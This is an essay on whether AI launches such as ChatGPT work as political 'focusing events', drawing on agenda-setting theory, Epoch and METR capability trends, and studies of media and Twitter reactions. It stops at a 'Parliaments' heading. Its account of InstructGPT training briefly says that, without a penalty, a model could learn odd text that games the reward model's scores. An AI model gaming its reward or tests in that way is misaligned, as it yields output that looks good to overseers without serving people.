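# AI product launches as focusing events: why steady progress still produces sudden policy attention

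## What a focusing event is, and whether a product launch can be one

Governments have paid attention to artificial intelligence in bursts. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year the White House had issued an executive order on AI and the British government had hosted an international summit on the dangers of AI. Some later models set off more government activity, while others drew hardly any reaction. Over the same years, most measures of what AI systems can do rose fairly steadily.

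Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, attention-grabbing event that puts a problem in front of the public and policymakers at the same time. They worked the idea out on disasters. The American political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, the 1997 book that made the concept measurable, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A new chatbot is an odd addition to that list. Whether it belongs there matters a good deal, because if AI goes on improving by degrees, launches may be the main occasions on which officials look up. (A launch here means the public release or announcement of an AI model or product, including the announcement of a model that its developer then withholds.)

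### Agendas, streams and windows

A government can work on only a few problems at once. The problems that officials take seriously at a given time make up the agenda, and most problems never reach it, however bad they are. John Kingdon, another American political scientist, tried to explain which ones do in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on interviews with people who made health and transport policy in Washington. He pictured three streams running through government more or less independently, and argued that policy changes when the streams meet.

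The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should address. Officials notice these through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, or an event that draws their attention. The policy stream consists of solutions that specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft, circulate and soften for years, often before anyone in power has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from organised groups and what Kingdon called the national mood.

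A dangerous crossing in a small town shows how a focusing event works. Residents have complained for years, and police have recorded a slow rise in collisions. The town's engineer designed and costed traffic lights years ago for a grant that never came. Then a car hits a child on the way to school, four months before a council election, and the council approves the money within weeks. Without the engineer's design, the council would have ordered a study, and the councillors would have moved on to another issue by the time it was finished.

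A policy window, in Kingdon's term, is the short period in which a problem, an available solution and political will coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that most windows close unused, because attention moves on quickly and workable solutions take a long time to develop. Someone therefore has to prepare a solution before attention arrives. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who do this and then attach their favoured solution to whatever problem comes up. Cairney and Zahariadis add, drawing on his theory, that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers already know that a solution exists.

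Reaching the agenda also doesn't mean a law will pass. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes later work by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that splits the policy window in two. During the agenda window, a problem is paired with a solution to produce a proposal. During the decision window, politicians fight over whether to adopt it. A launch could easily open the first window without affecting the second.

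### Birkland's criteria, and how a launch fares on them

Kingdon thought that statistics alone seldom get a problem noticed and that problems "need a little push". The push could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. Birkland wanted something he could measure, so he narrowed the idea to a particular kind of event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, gives his 1997 definition in full. The event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable geographical area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event virtually simultaneously.

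He called such things "potential" focusing events, since nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. In a later conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland says plainly that the theory works only in retrospect. How focal an event was depends on what followed it, and in his own work he looked at the next two years.

A launch like ChatGPT's best meets the last criterion, that policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time, because both could open the same web page on the same day. This would no longer be true if a developer showed a model to a government body before releasing it, or described a model to the press but let only a few organisations use it. Officials might then know much more than the public, and know it sooner.

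ChatGPT's launch was sudden for the public but less so for specialists, who already knew the kind of language model it ran on. DeLeo and colleagues decline to call COVID-19 sudden, partly because experts had expected something like it. By that standard, most AI launches would not be sudden either.

A focusing event is supposed to be rare, but companies release AI models many times a year. Launches that people outside the industry notice are rare, but counting only those defines the cause by its effect. A fair test has to select launches by a feature that an observer could have recorded on launch day, such as whether the product was free or did something no public product had done before.

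The definition also concerns where the harm falls. Flying is safer than driving, yet plane crashes get onto the agenda more readily than road deaths. Birkland, following Kingdon, attributes this to a crash harming many people in one place at one time. A launch reaches many countries at once and threatens no particular town. It might still qualify under the phrase "community of interest", since illustrators or teachers might see themselves as the people about to suffer.

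A product launch fits the harm criterion in the definition least well. Nobody gets hurt when a company releases a chatbot that works. The definition also covers events that only suggest harm, so the release of a program that writes passable essays can qualify if people see it as a sign of cheating in schools, lost jobs, or what a stronger successor might do. But someone has to interpret it that way and persuade others, whereas pictures of oiled wildlife persuaded people of the harm after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989.

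A focusing event can occur without casualties. Birkland counts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania among his cases, though he notes that it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. He also records that industry representatives argued before Congress that the plant's layers of safety equipment had worked. A product launch is easier to defend than an accident. Birkland draws on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study why policies stay stable for long periods and then change abruptly, for the idea that rising attention to a problem is usually negative and loosens the hold of whoever controlled the policy before. A launch, however, brings admiration as well as alarm, and the attention may lead to a subsidy as easily as to a rule.

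A strict reader would accept that a launch meets one criterion, dispute three or four others, and probably conclude that it is not a focusing event. I wouldn't take that to settle much about politics, and neither would the people who wrote the definition.

COVID-19 doesn't fit the definition either. DeLeo and colleagues found that it was rare and harmful, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one area, and American officials knew about it before the public did. Yet of the six disease outbreaks whose effects they estimated, COVID-19 had the largest effect on mentions in the *Congressional Record* and stories in the *New York Times*, and Congress had passed eleven laws in response by the autumn of 2020. They had only nine months of pandemic data, and product launches, unlike pandemics, don't kill people. Still, an event can take over the agenda without meeting most of the criteria.

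### Staged events

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of tweets about ChatGPT, that product launches can serve as focusing events. They keep Birkland's idea of a datable event that draws attention and whose meaning people then dispute, but they don't require the event to be an accident. In their account it may be "sudden or staged", and it need not cause harm, because an impressive feat shows people a technology's promise just as a disaster shows them its risks. Most people have little direct experience of a new technology, so either kind of event gives them something definite to talk about.

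Rauchfleisch and colleagues also study a different result from Birkland, looking at how the public makes sense of a technology rather than what happens to the government's agenda. Many people can post about a chatbot without any minister taking an interest, so their argument covers only the first half of the path from launch to policy. A 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which Signé summarises, provides some evidence on the second half. Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media led the attention of American policymakers, but only where people discussed the economic side of AI. Discussion of ethics had no such influence.

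Launches are also planned, which makes it harder to call them focusing events. Birkland observes that scholars mostly reserve the term for unexpected events outside the control of the main actors, who cannot gain an advantage by planning one in advance. A company picks the date of its launch, writes the announcement and stands to profit. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, do call ChatGPT's launch a focusing event in Kingdon's sense, and they think it speeds up the concentration of power in large technology companies, much the sort of advantage that the narrower usage rules out. But a company has little control over the response to its launch, including whether a legislator comes away wanting to buy the product or to require a license for it.

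Kingdon's older, looser definition easily covers product launches. It includes symbols, and one of his examples was itself a product, the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. It also includes personal experience, which would cover an official who tries a chatbot at home and is shaken by it. Birkland wants to drop both categories because, he argues, they have no definite time and place, but a launch does have a date. Kingdon also held, however, that symbols reinforce something already taking place and seldom start it. If launches work as the scanner did, they should speed up policies that officials were already considering.

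### Gradual takeoff and two arguments about governments

Writers on AI safety use "gradual takeoff" for a path to very powerful AI that runs through many intermediate systems over years, without one abrupt jump. The term doesn't imply that the outcome will be good or bad, and the same premise supports opposite conclusions about whether governments will be ready.

There are two views of how gradual AI progress affects policy. The hopeful view is that if each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, officials can see what is coming, make small mistakes on weak systems, and pass rules before the strong ones arrive. The other view is that officials act on what gets their attention, and a gradual problem may never get it because no particular day marks the moment to act. Officials would then have extra time to prepare but not use it.

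DeLeo and colleagues sort disease outbreaks by how fast cases mount and how long the episode lasts. Avian influenza built up slowly over several years, and American policymakers used the time to revisit how emergency response was organised and the liability laws for vaccine makers. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s also grew slowly, but each was soon over, and they mostly failed to attract American policymakers' attention. Even the avian influenza preparations were limited, since such measures tend to improve readiness for a hazard without addressing its causes.

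AI progress looks more like avian influenza in its length, but the comparison is weaker for indicators, which is what Kingdon's followers call the statistics that track a problem. Health departments employ people to read case counts, and everyone agrees that more cases are worse. People don't agree on what a rising score on an AI test means, and many officials would take it as good news. Officials can ignore even grim statistics. A college textbook chapter, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, says that reports of rising opioid deaths drew policymakers' attention, but that officials often ignore such changes.

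Launches could save the hopeful argument about gradual takeoff by dividing steady progress into dated events. A series of launches might do this even if a single launch doesn't. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan (now Taylor, their co-author) in which single events tended not to open policy windows, but an accumulation of them did. A gradual takeoff would then be useful only if launches actually trigger policy attention and someone has a solution ready when they do.

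### What would count as evidence

The simplest evidence that a launch prompted an official act is that the act came weeks after the launch and no election, budget or summit calendar had already set its date. Birkland's two-year window is too long for this test, because several major launches fall within any two years and an analyst could credit the same law to each of them.

Official documents provide better evidence of motive. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines which focusing events and indicators were cited in 63 strategic AI documents that the United States government published between 2016 and 2020. The great majority concerned economic benefits and competition with other countries; few concerned social or ethical harm. Hearings, orders and laws after 2022 can be examined in the same way, to see whether they cite a launch and as evidence of what.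 A mention by itself is weak evidence that the launch motivated the policy, because politicians often use recent news to justify plans they already had. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted much of the USA Patriot Act for years before Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

That makes the state of policy before the launch the hardest test. Baumgartner and Jones, whom Birkland cites, found that the civilian nuclear option in the United States was for practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe ended it. Schiff's article, last revised in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, describes an American AI policy agenda already full of proposals on research funding, skilled workers, access to data and military uses. A launch contributes less to a law that only carries out such proposals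 than to one that takes up something new, though it may still contribute, since Birkland allows that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend. The strongest evidence against launches as focusing events comes from cases where policy was already moving just as fast before the launch, and cases where an equally capable model came out and officials did nothing.

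## How continuous AI progress has been, and how that is measured

An analyst who claims that officials ignored a model as capable as one they reacted to needs a score for each model and a rough estimate of how fast scores were already rising. If the launched model's score fit a years-long upward trend, something other than a sudden jump in capability caused the burst of attention that followed.

Progress counts as continuous when a line fitted to past models' scores predicts the next model's score fairly well. A jump is a score well above that line, and analysts can usefully measure its size as the months or years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. If the best score has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above the line, the model is a third of a year, or four months, ahead of trend. Stating the gap in months also lets them compare jumps on tests that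 use different units.

The size of the step from one model to the next is a much worse guide, because outsiders see progress only when a company releases something. At the same 15 points a year, the public sees steps of 2.5 points if the leading company releases a model every two months, and a single step of 15 if it releases one a year. The model that arrives after a year without releases is zero months ahead of trend, though it may feel like a leap to anyone who last tried a chatbot twelve months before.

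### One score from many tests

Most benchmarks, the tests used to measure AI models, don't stay useful long enough for anyone to draw such a line. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better.

Epoch addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch describes a version built from 41 benchmarks, and the science-communication group Globaia reports that the count had passed 50 by November 2026. No model has taken every test, so Epoch works out how hard the tests are from the models that took several of them. If models that score 80% on one test score only 20% on another, the second test is harder, and Epoch can then place a model that has taken only the second test on the same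 scale. A model's score rises when it does better on harder tests. A test counts as hard if AI systems find it hard, even if people don't.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. The table lists the models that set a new record on release, in the data that Epoch downloaded on 1 September 2026. The differences in the last column are calculated from unrounded scores.

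| Release | Model | Developer | ECI | Gain on the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 6.0 |
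| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 1.2 |
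| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The record barely moved for almost a year after GPT-4. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, companies set eleven new records in under eighteen months, none by more than 3.2 points.

The two big steps came in the autumn of 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch fits one straight line to the record-setting models that don't reason this way, which gained about 6 points a year, and another to those that do, which gained 14. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. o1, released in December, was more than 8 points above the older line, roughly sixteen months ahead, and outside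 the range where Epoch would have expected 90% of new models to fall. That is a jump by the definition above, and the clearest one in the series.

Epoch has also described the same period without a jump. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grows 90% faster from April 2024 onwards, and its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 after. April was five months before the first reasoning model came out. The two descriptions differ partly because this analysis starts in December 2021 and the two-line version starts in 2023. The method also contributes, because a single line with one bend has to place that bend at some date, and the autumn jump pulls the later part of the line upwards. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that assuming one breakpoint is a simplification and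 that real accelerations might be more continuous.

The evidence that the slope changed is stronger than the evidence for when it changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the measures, and a pair of straight lines predicted unseen data best.

The index has wide margins of error. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, more than five months of progress at the current rate, so the index can't detect a jump of two or three months in a single model. Epoch also warns that its estimates before 2023 are very uncertain, so the index can't show whether ChatGPT, whose launch in November 2022 started the policy activity, was ahead of any trend.

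### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures them in human working time, a unit that is easier to picture. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to finish each one. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate changes with task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour completes about half the tasks that take a person an hour, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones.

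METR can put very different tests on one scale because it measures tasks by how long they take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original 2025 study combined three benchmarks, ranging from programming steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which experts get eight hours. According to Globaia's account of METR's data, the horizon grew from about 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, which is about fifteen doublings.

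METR first estimated that AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, were doubling every seven months. Epoch finds that this growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, half a year after the acceleration in its own index. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

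These rates depend on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and dropped or repaired tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. With the new task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*). Estimated yearly growth rose from less than fivefold to about sevenfold, although no AI model had changed.

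By then the test suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Estimating where a model's success rate crosses 50% requires tasks that it fails about half the time, and the longest task in the suite takes a person about 30 hours. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the statistician's assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to one such assumption that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR now treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Globaia's copy of the chart, on a page with figures from November 2026, still ended in April, so we can't tell from time horizons whether there was a jump during most of 2026.

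### How a metric can create or hide a jump

Researchers have disagreed over whether AI abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored. They were debating model size rather than release dates, but scoring can also make steady progress from one release to the next look sudden.

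If a problem has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves it about 3% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. With partial credit, the model's score rises steadily from 70 to 80 to 90, but if only the final answer counts, its score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic problems by how close the answer came, a sharp rise in scores became a smooth one.

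That explains many sudden rises, but they can still matter. A program that is 90% correct may not run at all, and the person who wanted it cares whether it works. An ability can therefore improve smoothly for years and still become useful within a few months.

The choice of questions matters as much as the marking. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical test of 1,000 equally difficult questions. Such a test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but not elsewhere, so scores stay near zero, rise sharply as models pass through the narrow band, and then stay near the top. A real leap in ability above or below the band does not show up in the scores. A test with questions of many difficulties covers a wider range, but it has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier. The index shares some of this problem because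 Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, and where the curve is steep, a small gain in general ability produces a large rise in that benchmark's score.

Even a well-made scale can't settle whether AI progress is linear. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so a one-unit gain may be a small improvement at one point on the scale and a giant one at another. The ECI rises in a roughly straight line over the same years in which time horizons double several times, and neither shape is more correct. Measuring jumps in months avoids part of this problem, because changing the scale doesn't change the date on which the trend passed a given score. But a record-breaking model scores higher than every earlier one, so the analyst still has to extend the trend, and the result depends on the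 scale.

### How far "smooth" holds

The word "continuous" describes progress on the index quite well from December 2024 to the summer of 2026. Records came often and in small steps, close to Epoch's trend line, and GPT-5 was almost exactly on it. The autumn of 2026 is harder to judge.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, and Globaia gives its ECI as 174. Epoch's trend line, projected from September data, would have reached about 168 that week, with a range of roughly 164 to 174. That puts the model about five months ahead of trend, at the edge of what Epoch would call normal scatter. Part of this lead may come from changes to the index, because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests. GPT-4 scored 126 in September but 122 in Globaia's version. If the refit stretched the top of the scale as well as the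 bottom, Fable 5.2's score and the September projection aren't strictly comparable.

Anthropic's internal data, which it let METR examine for eleven weeks, also provide evidence of a steeper slope. METR fitted two lines to Anthropic's own version of the index, and Globaia reads their slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's ratio between the two slopes as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that it falls to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models. Anthropic may have trailed its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, in which case 1.4 is more accurate for AI as a whole. Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

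METR attaches caveats to the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't check much of the rest because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top.

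METR's estimate also includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz allows that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once in the spring of 2026 and otherwise continued at the same rate. That jump was Claude Mythos Preview. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found the model about on trend by Epoch's index and ahead of trend by Anthropic's. A company can thus see its own progress speed up months before the public record shows it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that even the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration at the time.

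Progress is much less smooth in single domains than on average. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models score higher on software engineering and lower on mathematics than their general ECI would predict, so one launch can be ahead of the trend in one field and behind it in another. In the comparison that Journal du Net printed, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of simulated robotics, against 39.4% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5, but only 89.3% against 87.2% on a test of operating a computer. The launch would have looked like a large advance to an official responsible for factories and like almost no change to one responsible for office work.

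A record score on the index does not mean that a model can do a job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

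## ChatGPT, November 2022: an existing kind of model opened to everyone

Epoch's index is too uncertain before 2023 to place ChatGPT on a trend line, but the history of OpenAI's models provides much of the missing evidence. When ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, software developers had been paying to use closely related models for months, and an earlier model it was developed from for about two years.

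### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company soon began selling access through an API, an interface that let other programs send text to the model and get text back. Developers were excited, but governments hardly reacted.

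GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued the user's text instead of answering. OpenAI later published an example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, about gravity and evolution, because a list of requests could plausibly continue the text. To get the explanation, users had to write the opening of a document in which one would naturally follow, or put several worked examples before the request.

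In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, the default on its API. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had asked contractors to write good answers to a range of requests, and trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and Ouyang's team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores d points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 73% for a gap of one point and 88% for two.

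The language model then answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The algorithm also penalised the language model for drifting far from the version that imitated people. Without the penalty, the model could have learned to produce strange text that scored well but that nobody would want to read.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. Much of what people later admired in ChatGPT came from this kind of tuning, and OpenAI's paying customers had been using models tuned this way since the start of the year.

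During 2022 OpenAI also sold newer models through the API, trained on computer code as well as prose. It later grouped these under the name GPT-3.5. ChatGPT was one of these models with more tuning. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI repeated the ranking and scoring on dialogue.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI changed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
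| 2020 | GPT-3 | Much larger than its predecessor | Developers, for a fee |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Tuned to follow instructions | Developers, for a fee |
| Spring 2022 onwards | GPT-3.5 models | Newer base model, also trained on code | Developers, for a fee |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Tuned for conversation, with a chat page | Anyone with an account, free |

OpenAI pitched the product in much the same way, as an incremental update to InstructGPT, according to a reporter who saw a demonstration the day before the launch and recalls it in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). OpenAI's launch post credits at least four people who also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, including Ouyang.

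### What the public got that developers didn't have

To use the earlier models, a person had to sign up for a developer's service, find the right page and know how to phrase a request, and hardly anyone outside the software industry had a reason to try. Price kept few people away, since by the autumn of 2022 the best of these models cost about two cents per 750 words.

ChatGPT removed those obstacles. It was a web page with a text box, and it used the earlier part of the conversation as context, so a user who disliked an answer could ask for a shorter one. The dialogue tuning also made it better at answering follow-up questions and admitting mistakes.

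In August 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, put a free chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online for Americans, but it drew little lasting interest. In November Meta released a free demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and took it offline within days because, according to Business Insider, it produced inaccurate information. Neither a free public chatbot nor a strong model used only by developers had been enough to cause a sensation. ChatGPT combined the two, and people outside the industry saw for the first time what developers had been buying.

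In the summer of 2022, an official could have spent a few cents to find out what language models could do. ChatGPT's launch gave officials very little new information about the technology, but it made what was already available much harder to miss.

### A launch that OpenAI expected to be small

The people who built ChatGPT say they didn't expect much from it. According to Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, an executive told staff in mid-November to release a free public chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks. Some were confused, because OpenAI had spent the whole year working towards GPT-4.

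Staff in other parts of OpenAI, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch when it happened, *The Atlantic* reported, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023). Some who did know bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a million users within five days.

Brockman later told *Forbes* that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and on the first anniversary he wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. Heaven interviewed several of the people involved for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, described ChatGPT as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, released partly to collect feedback on its flaws. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said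 they hadn't wanted "to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what people intend, said of the reaction, "Like, honestly, we don't understand." Futurism took the title of its article, *Like, honestly, we don't understand. We don't know*, from his remark.

Most of these are recollections from after the success, and a company has something to gain from a story about stumbling into it. But two pieces of evidence date from before anyone knew how the launch would go. One is the modest pitch to the reporter. The other is the thread in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the product and called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". (In the same thread he predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal".)

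Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the launch as a carefully staged media event, engineered to create spectacle and supported by coordinated announcements. OpenAI did write a post, brief at least one reporter and choose to make the product free. But its two-week deadline and highest guess of 100,000 users don't fit an engineered spectacle.

OpenAI chose ChatGPT's launch date but didn't plan the public reaction, which was the part that mattered politically. This weakens the objection that a launch is too planned to count as a focusing event. ChatGPT's launch was closer to an unplanned event than most later ones, whose developers knew from ChatGPT what a launch could do.

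### Who talked about it, and how the mood changed

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, from 1.6 million users in 117 countries. Their data end on 1 February 2023, so their study is the least affected by later events. About a fifth of the users first tweeted about ChatGPT in the first twelve days. The number of tweets then fell until the new year and rose again in January, after news of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and of a paid version of ChatGPT.

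They used an OpenAI model to judge whether each tweet about OpenAI's product was favourable. One of them checked 500 of the judgements by hand and agreed with 87%, which eases the concern that the method is circular. The model rated 51% of the tweets neutral and 31% positive, which leaves about 18% negative.

Programmers and statisticians joined early, while writers and editors tended to join later. Users were more likely to post something positive if their jobs demanded more mathematics, and less likely if their jobs demanded more writing. The effects were modest. Each extra point of writing skill required by a job lowered the odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet by about a tenth. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book he had made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded angrily.

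The discussion became more critical as the weeks went on. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that this happened mainly because sceptics joined, while the early enthusiasts kept their opinions. Suppose 100 people are talking in December and half are favourable. If another 100 join in January and a fifth of them are favourable, the favourable share drops from 50% to 35% although nobody has changed their mind.

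Their data support the claim that sceptics arrived late better than the claim that early users hadn't cooled. They gave each user one average score, and users who joined later had lower scores. To show that the early users hadn't cooled, they would need to compare what the same people wrote in December and in January. They could also identify an occupation for only about 31% of users, and programmers and journalists make up a far larger share of Twitter users than of the population.

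If this is right, ChatGPT seems to have brought people with an existing interest into the argument one group after another, starting with those who stood to gain, whereas a disaster alarms people who had given the hazard little thought. This matters for policy because an official who followed the discussion in the first two weeks would have heard mostly from people who liked the product.

### Six times as many articles

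*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is based on 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Eight sites are American, five British and five Indian, and the articles cover the six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over six times as many, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

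Coverage grew most on the sites that had written least about AI. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection came from before the launch, and the Indian sites published roughly ten times as much after it as before. *Forbes*, which already wrote about AI more than any of the others, published over six times as much. On most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT by name, so many were about AI in general.

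Danger also came up in a larger share of articles. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380, mostly because total coverage grew. The change in tone accounted for only a small part of the increase.

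Two of the researchers then read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Many of the new worries were practical, including cheating in exams and more convincing email fraud, but vague references to the risks of AI also roughly doubled. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, stayed at about 1.9%.

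Labels for leaders, which cover chief executives as well as politicians, made up about 1.7 times as large a share of the text as before. This is consistent with AI moving onto the agenda, but profiles of Sam Altman could equally explain it.

Gradual growth in interest does not explain an increase this large, although coverage was already rising before November. Image generators had reached the public that summer, and Ryazanov and colleagues think that reports about them were already adding to coverage. Anyone could see what those generators did, yet they caused much less discussion than ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that this is because more jobs involve writing than making pictures, people find it harder to tell AI text from human text, and Microsoft's backing gave ChatGPT weight. Microsoft's backing can explain why attention lasted, but the company's announcement came in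 January, after ChatGPT had reached its first million users.

### Parliaments

Tweets and articles show that the public noticed. Whether legislators did is a separate matter, and there the evidence is thinner.

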